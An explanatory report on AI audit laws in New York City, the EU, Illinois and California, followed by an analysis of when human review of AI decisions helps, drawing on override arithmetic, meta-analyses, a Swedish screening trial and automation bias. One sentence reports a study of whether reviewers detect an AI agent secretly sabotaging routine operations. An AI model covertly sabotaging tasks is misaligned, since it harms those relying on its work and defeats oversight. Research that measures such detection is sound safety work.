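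In a longer search, Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all of it would fall under the law. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection of audits. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so readers couldn't see whether the figures had changed.

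### Gaps in the figures

The audits that do exist can mislead, partly because many applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 women and 90 of 250 men, so women's selection rate is 0.83 times men's. Another 100 applicants left the question blank, and the tool selected 20 of them. If all 100 were women, the true ratio would be 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues found that such missing data could often move a tool from apparent compliance with the four-fifths rule to a violation.

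Combining data from different jobs can also hide unequal selection rates. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for a worked example that appears to merge data from several employers before calculating the ratio. Suppose that for one job a tool selects 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, and for another it selects 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men. The ratio is 0.5 for women in the first job and 0.67 for men in the second. In the merged data, the tool selects 80 of 200 women and 80 of 200 men, so the ratio is 1, and an applicant for the first job would not learn from it that the tool selected women at half the rate of men.

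The auditor often can't investigate further because most employers lease their software from a vendor, and neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's model or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. So an audit can meet the legal requirements with little more than a table of selection rates.

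### One case or seventeen?

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review found enforcement "ineffective".

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where employers had posted the results. All 32 companies came from lists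 of employers that had published audits, so the review provides little information about the much larger number that had published nothing.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's public helpline with their own complaints. Most of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants are often unaware of the software, according to a statement from the Comptroller's office reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), and those who are unaware can't complain about it.

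The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations on its own initiative, or to investigate all of the Comptroller's 17 cases. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that the law allows this and that the department rarely tried.

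The law has produced more than a hundred public audits, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers stopped using the tools, even without enforcement. Whether that helped applicants depends on how fair the human recruiters were, and nobody audits them. *Null Compliance* could not determine whether the law was reducing discrimination or increasing it. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

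### The European Union's three kinds of check

A vendor that sells the same hiring software in the EU will face stricter requirements but, in most cases, no outside auditor. The AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk, along with software that decides on public benefits. Before the provider puts such a system on the market, it must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. For these systems, the provider does the assessment itself by reviewing its quality management, technical documents and design process. It then signs a declaration that the system conforms. In ISO/IEC terms, this is a first-party check.

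Outside organisations, called notified bodies, are required mainly for some biometric systems and for many products that already needed outside approval before the AI Act, such as certain medical devices. Biometric systems are particularly likely to need one if the provider hasn't fully applied the official technical standards.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to hiring and benefits systems from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that were already regulated, the new date is 2 August 2028. Europe therefore has no record of high-risk conformity assessments to compare with New York's record.

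The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect earlier, on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules are for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. A developer can show that it complies by signing the EU's code of practice, which allows most evaluators at least 20 business days.

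Signatories agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test these models in addition to running their own tests. Developers can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception is realistic, given how few organisations can do the work, but it also means that a shortage of evaluators lowers the standard. Evaluators examine the model's risks directly and supply evidence, but the developer still decides whether the risk is acceptable, subject to the Commission's supervision.

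The EU's most conventional audit requirement is in another law, the Digital Services Act. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. These audits cover AI mainly in the systems that recommend posts and videos or choose advertisements. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations. It must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report.

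The Digital Services Act also limits commercial ties between platforms and their auditors more than most AI laws do. The platform still chooses the audit firm, but the firm can't have sold it other related services in the previous year, can't sell it any in the following year, and can't audit it for more than ten years in a row.

### Illinois: a yearly audit of the developer

American states began with disclosure. California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois copied much of this and added an audit requirement, which DLA Piper (2026) identifies as the main difference. The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

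The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires audits only of a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies covered. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. It measures the computing used in training rather than the danger a model poses, so a developer that finds a way to train an equally capable model with less computing could keep that model outside the law.

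Even so, these criteria are much harder to reinterpret than New York City's, because revenue and the amount of computing are numbers, not an employer's description of how much weight it gives a score. From January 2027 each large developer must also file a disclosure statement, and a state agency will publish a list of those that have filed, which New York City does not do. If a company on the list has no audit on its website when one is due, the public will know that something is wrong.

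The developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no notes away.

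The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation
- an assessment of its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- the names of those who took part, and any conflicts of interest
- the methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state agency and the Attorney General. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, if it describes what it removed and why. The state can ask to see the report, but the text makes that access subject to the same redactions. The Attorney General may therefore have to decide whether to sue without seeing everything the auditor saw. Redactions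 can leave out a lot of evidence, as when Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment.

Only the Illinois Attorney General can sue a developer for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state agency can also fine a developer $1,000 a day, after a hearing, for a missing or false disclosure statement. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Illinois penalties alone are unlikely to deter a large developer, though a public lawsuit over false safety claims might.

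The Act also does little about the incentives that distorted the pollution audits in Gujarat. The developer chooses the auditor and can replace it the following year, and no official is required to repeat any of the auditor's work.

### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that together create a system for approving and registering AI auditors (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Neither law requires any company to have an audit.

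The first, SB 813, creates a category of approved auditors called independent verification organisations. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the application requirements and criteria by January 2028, after consulting groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an organisation may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee can't depend on the findings. The organisation must also be free of the company's control. The agency will set procedures for suspending organisations that misrepresent their work, have conflicts of interest or fail to protect confidential material.

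A company might volunteer for an audit because it could help defend against a lawsuit. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends a dangerous dose and the patient sues the developer. Under SB 813, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can present the audit as a sign of care, and the patient can answer that the auditor never tested doses for children. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier draft would have presumed a certified developer had taken reasonable care, leaving the patient to prove otherwise. The enacted version gives developers less reason to look for an easy certificate, but also less reason to have an audit at all.

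The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering with the state. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't assess their own earlier work or assign someone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Nobody on the audit may negotiate for a job at the company while it is under way, which would exclude an evaluator in the position of the METR staff member who was in talks with Anthropic. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature dropped this.

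The auditor's report must list what it didn't assess and any important gaps in the evidence, which would make a thin audit easier to recognise. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require either to publish it. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, but it will depend partly on the public to report misconduct. New York's experience suggests that few people will do so if they can't see the audits.

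### A company's own rules, or safety itself

Audit laws differ considerably in whether they require an auditor to check that a developer did what it promised or to examine whether the system is safe.

| Law | Is an outside check compulsory? | What the auditor or assessor examines |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, if the employer's tool is covered | Selection rates by sex and race, with no pass mark |
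| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually not | Whether the system meets the Act's own requirements |
| EU code of practice | For signatories, with exceptions | The risks of the model itself |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes | Compliance with the Act, including how well the platform reduces serious risks |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Compliance with disclosure rules and the developer's own safety framework |
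| California SB 813 | No | Risks or legal compliance, depending on the engagement |
| California AB 1405 | No | Internal controls needed to comply with state law |

Under the Illinois Act, the developer writes a safety framework that describes how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act lists the topics to cover, but the company sets the thresholds. For example, a developer might promise to delay a release if more than half of a panel of biologists find the model useful for making a weapon. If 40 per cent find it useful, the company can release the model, and the auditor should report that the company followed its framework. The auditor can recommend better compliance procedures, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether 40 per cent is acceptable.

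The enacted text limits the audit to compliance with one section of the Act, a slightly narrower scope than some summaries suggest. Skadden, for example, describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in another section, though the auditor would still see how the developer's framework deals with incidents.

The audited section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the auditor one way to assess safety itself. If a company publishes a claim that the risk is very low, an auditor who takes the section seriously has to consider whether the claim was reasonable. A cautious auditor might only check that someone at the company had written down a justification. How the first auditors interpret this clause could matter more than the rest of the report's required contents.

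According to a State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of California's SB 813 separated the two tasks, with one kind of audit for compliance with state law and another against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law drops the second kind from its definition of a covered audit, so a voluntary safety review like METR's may fall outside AB 1405's registration and independence rules, which apply only to covered audits. SB 813 still requires approved organisations to have expertise in assessing risk and doesn't limit them to compliance work.

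Checking whether a company follows its own framework has some value, because a developer that ignores its published promises is harder to trust on everything else. It is also a practical place to start, since auditors have no accepted test for many catastrophic risks. But a headline such as "company passes independent safety audit" could mislead readers, as happened in New York. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news coverage claiming that Local Law 144 made companies prove their software was free of bias.

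### Federal proposals

No federal law requires an AI audit. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require the largest AI companies to have their language models independently audited. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, the first time it had backed a federal mandate of this kind. According to CBS, the auditors would assess the safety of the companies' technology, which goes further than what Illinois requires.

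In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is a pledge, not a statute, and it doesn't give a regulator the power to choose the auditor or to fine a company that stops cooperating.

Anthropic has written its own AI safety bill, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. Evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the provision.

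Supporters of audit laws often compare them with financial auditing. Citizen Portal reported that, at a hearing on AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, argued that business depends on audited accounts and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that she wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

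The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. Its representative told the same hearing that the field has no objective standards for judging auditors, and that a register without them would encourage poor audits and create distrust. New York's experience partly supports this, since vague rules about data and access produced audits that are hard to interpret. But the larger failures there happened because employers could decide for themselves whether the law applied, and the city rarely checked. Better auditing standards would not have fixed either problem.

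*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who delay leave people exposed to serious harm. The report favours laws that, like California's existing disclosure act, let companies design their own safety practices and give the government ways to verify them. It also says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, sees the two new California laws as a foundation for later requirements and told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

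Some companies would accept state rules if the rules were consistent across states. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The Trump administration strongly opposes any state regulation of AI developers, according to Skadden.

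Illinois will let developers comply with a future federal regime instead of the state's, but only if the federal one includes independent audits at least roughly as strict. Congress could still override the state law entirely. The first Illinois audits aren't due until 2028, so this could happen before anyone has carried one out.

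## When does human review improve decisions?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of hiring and benefits software but usually no outside auditor, so a lot depends on the person who reviews the system's output. A reviewer can correct the system's mistakes but can also overturn correct decisions. Review makes decisions more accurate only if it corrects more mistakes than it introduces.

### The arithmetic of overrides

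For a yes-or-no decision, the result depends on three rates. The system gets a share e of cases wrong. The reviewer corrects a share c of those errors, and wrongly overturns a share w of the system's correct answers. Review then changes accuracy by:

e × c − (1 − e) × w

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 10 per cent of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 40 per cent of the errors fixes 40 decisions. If the reviewer also overturns 5 per cent of the 900 correct decisions, that adds 45 new errors, leaving 5 fewer correct decisions than the system would have made alone. If the reviewer overturns only 2 per cent, that adds 18 new errors, for a net gain of 22 correct decisions.

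A more accurate system is harder for human reviewers to improve. If 1 per cent of 1,000 decisions are wrong, reviewers have only 10 errors to find and 990 correct decisions they could wrongly overturn.

| System's error rate (e) | Correct answers overturned (w) | Errors fixed (c = 40%) | Errors added | Net change per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| 10% | 2% | 40 | 18 | +22 |
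| 1% | 2% | 4 | 20 | −16 |
| 1% | 0.4% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 4 | 1 | +3 |

The same reviewer who gained 22 decisions with the first system loses 16 with the better one. To break even, a reviewer must be nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one when the system errs in 10 per cent of cases, and 99 times as likely when it errs in 1 per cent.

The formula slightly overstates the benefit of review when there are more than two possible answers, because reviewers can replace one wrong answer with another. It can also understate the benefit if e is only an average. Suppose the system handles 1,000 cases a day and errs in 10 per cent of them on 19 days out of 20, but on the twentieth day it receives the wrong tax file and errs in half. With c at 40 per cent and w at 5 per cent, review adds a net 5 errors on each ordinary day, or 95 in total, but removes a net 175 on the bad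 day. Review therefore reduces errors overall, provided that the reviewer is still attentive after 19 days of mostly correct answers.

### When some errors cost more than others

The formula counts every error equally, though some errors often do more harm than others. In the invented benefits office, nine in ten of the 500 flags each month are correct, so e is 10 per cent. With c at 40 per cent and w at 5 per cent, caseworkers release the payments of 20 households whose claims were in order, and wrongly clear 22 or 23 faulty claims. Review therefore slightly increases the number of errors. But a wrongly stopped payment can leave a family unable to pay its rent, while a missed discrepancy may cost the city a small sum that it can recover later. If a wrongly stopped payment does at least 13 per cent more harm than a missed discrepancy, review reduces the total harm.

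To allow for this, the office can multiply each term in the formula by the harm done by the errors it counts. If a system errs in only 1 per cent of cases and a reviewer overturns 2 per cent of its correct answers, each error fixed would have to be about five times as harmful as each error added for review to be worthwhile. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, similarly argue that in radiology and bail decisions, where rare errors can be extremely harmful, it may be worth including people who can reduce the number of those errors, even if AI is more accurate on average. That depends on whether the reviewers catch the harmful errors, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

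### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues wrote the best-known analysis of how well people and AI perform together. Their search found 5,126 papers, and the 74 that met their criteria reported 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had to measure the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

Hedges' g expresses the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, so it can be used to compare studies that used different scales. People working with AI did better than people working alone, with g = 0.64, a medium to large difference. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with g = −0.23 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07, so on average it would have been better to leave the task to the stronger of the two.

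The effect depended on the type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as a caseworker does, human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better (g = +0.19). This gain was not statistically significant, because only 34 results concerned such tasks, but the difference between the two types of task was.

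It mattered even more who was better alone. If people were better than the AI, working together produced a gain over both (g = +0.46). If the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One team of researchers had run the same experiment with different kinds of material, which makes the contrast easy to see:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
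| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who knew birds could tell when the AI had made a mistake, while people who could barely recognise a fake review had little basis for overruling it. In more than 95 per cent of the systems analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so these results apply fairly directly to human review. Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference.

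The average is a poor guide to any particular workplace because results varied widely between experiments. Some participants were doctors, and others were students or people doing small paid tasks online. Researchers chose the tasks, and real offices may organise the work better or worse. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a later review, points out that the experiments predate the most capable language models and mostly tested simpler systems that sort cases into categories.

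### Do newer models change the result?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis*, they combine 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured AI alone, the combinations again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, with g = −0.35. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

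AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this update, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. The update also covers only peer-reviewed experiments, many of which probably used models that were outdated by publication. Still, the same pattern appeared in a set of studies that barely overlaps with the 2024 set, so the 2024 result is much less likely to be peculiar to older systems.

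In the update, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, so other features of those experiments may explain it. In 2024, only three experiments had tried a fixed division of this kind, too few to show an effect.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured both terms of the override formula. They gave 3,957 questions to recent AI models and to 416 paid raters, with at least three raters per question. The questions covered work that an overseer of AI might do, such as checking facts or spotting deception and unsafe plans. One model, from Anthropic's Sonnet family, answered 65.3 per cent correctly. The raters' most common answer would have corrected the model on 12.7 per cent of the questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.5 per cent. Always using the raters' answer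 would therefore have lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. Always choosing the correct answer when only one of the two was right would have raised accuracy to 78 per cent.

Shi and colleagues then showed raters three possible answers from the model, with reasons. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but both terms of the formula did. The raters' accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent on questions the model had got wrong and rose by 7.3 percentage points on questions it had got right. With the model's help, they made fewer mistakes of their own but also caught fewer of the model's. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison of the groups does not establish that the help caused the difference.

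Reviewers can add less when the AI is much stronger than they are. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini against people without special expertise. The model was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the people 49.9 per cent. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, and the best method of combining their answers gained 0.4 points over the model alone. The study was too small to show that a gain of that size was real, and experts might have done better.

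Experts don't always add to an AI system's accuracy either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians working with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 clinical studies, reports that AI can help clinicians, especially junior ones, but that clinicians and AI together rarely perform as well as their combined strengths would allow. Junior doctors may gain most because the AI knows more than they do, which would also make it harder for them to correct it.

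People who are less accurate than an AI overall can still improve the results if they decide only the cases where they do better. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI fact-checker and paid raters judge 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time and individual raters 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters' majority answer was right 71.3 per cent of the time, against 60.5 per cent for the AI. Using the raters' answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. It reached 91.3 per cent when the raters could also see the evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict.

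### The Swedish mammography trial

A breast cancer screening trial in Sweden provides much stronger evidence from real work. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their scans (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

In the standard method, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, software first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about a tenth of the total. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier safety analysis of the trial by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that radiologists saw the risk score from the start. They first read the images without the software's marks on suspicious areas, then looked again with the marks, which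 appeared only for scores of 8 or above. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings for the first 80,000 women | 46,345 | 83,231 |

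Radiologists with AI support found a larger share of the cancers with no more false alarms, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial met its goal of showing that AI support would not increase interval cancers by more than 20 per cent, but it did not show that AI support reduces them.

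The trial shows that AI improved on the work of two radiologists, but it had no group in which AI worked alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists improved on the AI. The trial tested one software product, and every scan was read in one Swedish centre, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. A less experienced team might miss more when it reads most scans only once.

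Results from elsewhere are similar. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. A similar share of women were called back in each group. Denmark's national programme found more cancers and had fewer false alarms after it introduced AI. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences may have contributed to the results.

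Screening also shows that what counts as a good decision depends on how bad each kind of error is. In the safety analysis, the two-radiologist group called back 817 women and found 203 cancers, or about three false alarms for every cancer. A programme that treated a false alarm and a missed cancer as equally bad would call back far fewer women and miss more cancers.

### When people add value

Reviewers are most useful when they have information the system lacks. A caseworker who phones an employer may learn that a worker changed jobs in March, which explains a discrepancy in the tax records. A caseworker who sees only the model's score and the records it used has much less to add. Reviewers also need to recognise when the system already has their information. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, partly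 because the radiologists treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own judgements. If a radiologist's judgement and the AI's prediction are based on the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate findings would be.

It also helps if people and the system make different errors. Of two equally accurate reviewers, the one who doesn't repeat the system's mistakes can be much more useful. Shi and colleagues compared people with two models and found that people's errors overlapped less with either model's than the models' errors did with each other. Adding a person to one model could therefore correct more errors than adding the other model, at least if someone knew when to trust the person. In a test by Xu and colleagues of whether reviewers could tell that an AI agent was secretly doing harm, people noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud,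 while the AI reviewer was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations.

Using extra information takes time. Each caseworker in the benefits office reviews 50 flagged files a month, which leaves time to call an employer and wait for an answer. With 500, each file would get less than 20 minutes, and the caseworker would have to decide most of them using only what is on the screen. But more time doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, raters who took much longer with the AI's help were not consistently more accurate. In the Swedish trial, the software directed the second radiologist's time to the scans most likely to show cancer.

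Reviewers also need to find out whether their decisions were right. A radiologist who calls a woman back can learn the result of the biopsy, and the screening programme can later count the cancers it missed. A caseworker who clears a file may never hear about it again. Without feedback, the caseworker can't learn which flags to distrust, and the city can't calculate c or w, so it can't tell whether its reviewers help. There is less direct evidence on feedback than on who is better at the task.

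These checks have to continue because both people and systems change. Jain and colleagues found that as raters improved with practice, even seeing the AI's evidence stopped helping them, and forms of help that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate. If a new version of the model reduces e, a reviewer who used to improve decisions may make them worse without reviewing any differently.

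### Reasons other than accuracy

A city might keep human review even if the review made decisions slightly less accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation. In those cases, the useful comparison is between a person with AI and a person without it, and people in the experiments usually did better with AI.

One such reason is dignity. Someone who is about to lose housing support may reasonably want to explain the situation to a person who can understand it and respond. A correct decision from a machine doesn't meet that need, and neither does a caseworker who can't change the result.

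A right of appeal can improve both fairness and accuracy. The claimant may give the person hearing the appeal evidence that the model never had, such as a letter or a payslip. But appeals reach only people who know about them and have the time and confidence to use them, so they can't replace checks on other cases.

Responsibility is another reason for human review. Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler write in *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance* that people will remain responsible for what AI does for the foreseeable future. A named official can give reasons, apologise and answer to a court or an elected council. That official need not be the caseworker who reviewed the file. If the city's managers chose the model, set the quota and decided what the screen would show, they are often better placed to answer for a wrong decision than a caseworker who had a few minutes to check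 it.

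## When is human review only cover?

A caseworker may have only a few minutes for each file and still sign the decision. The city can then truthfully say that a human reviewed every case, even if the caseworkers rarely had a real chance to change the result. This nominal review shields the organisation from criticism but does little for the claimant.

### How review becomes nominal

Automation bias is the best-known cause of ineffective human review, and experience doesn't prevent it. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of experience. Training also has limited effect. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which the bias persisted even after people had been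 trained and explicitly told to check the system.

Attention also fades when errors are rare. If a system makes one mistake in 1,000 cases and a reviewer checks 40 cases a day, the reviewer will see a mistake about once every five weeks, after agreeing with the system roughly 1,000 times. Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied industrial automation, pointed out in 1983 that companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". People also lose skills they no longer use. Elish (2019) notes in *Moral Crumple Zones* that pilots generally become less aware of what the aircraft is doing as automation increases, so they may be poorly prepared when it suddenly hands back control.

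Even an alert reviewer needs time and information. According to the EDPS, social media moderators often have only seconds to judge a post that software has flagged. A reviewer who sees only the system's score can check whether it looks plausible, but not whether it is right. Explanations don't necessarily help. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong antidepressant recommendations with easily understood explanations significantly reduced the accuracy of the clinicians' choices.

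Some reviewers can see a mistake but don't have the authority to correct it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally override the result, but they had heavy workloads and no clear rules on when to intervene. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

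Penalties can have the same effect as a ban. A reviewer who follows a wrong recommendation can blame the system, while one who overrides a correct recommendation can blame nobody else. Targets add to the pressure. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and often issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management rewarded volume over accuracy, and many staff processed them without proper review.

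The EDPS lists twelve assumptions that organisations make about human oversight and that often turn out to be false:

| Assumption | Why it can fail |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | Real conditions vary, as when a Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016 |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | It may have no way of recognising them |
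| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | A recommendation affects which options people consider |
| A decision isn't automated if a human supervises it | The human may simply accept the output |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences of disagreeing |
| People and machines work better together | They can combine human slowness with software's inflexibility |
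| Reviewers have the means to override | The controls may be slow, unclear or missing |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | A neat explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing |
| Oversight makes up for a faulty system | Many faults are too subtle for reviewers to notice |
| Reviewers know what to do | Nobody may have told them when to step in |
| Reviewers are able to do it | People are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency |
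| Reviewers intend to protect the people affected | Their employer may reward something else |

Each of these assumptions is sometimes true. The Swedish radiologists, for example, worked well with their software. But it is a mistake to rely on an assumption without checking whether it holds in a particular workplace.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

Most of these causes lead reviewers to agree with the system too often. A large experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, shows that review can also fail when reviewers disagree with it all the time. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether bank and human resources staff would stop an AI system from discriminating by gender and nationality.

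The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. They then used the results to train two kinds of AI, "generic" and "fair". Both used age, education, income and an interview score, but only the "generic" AI also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

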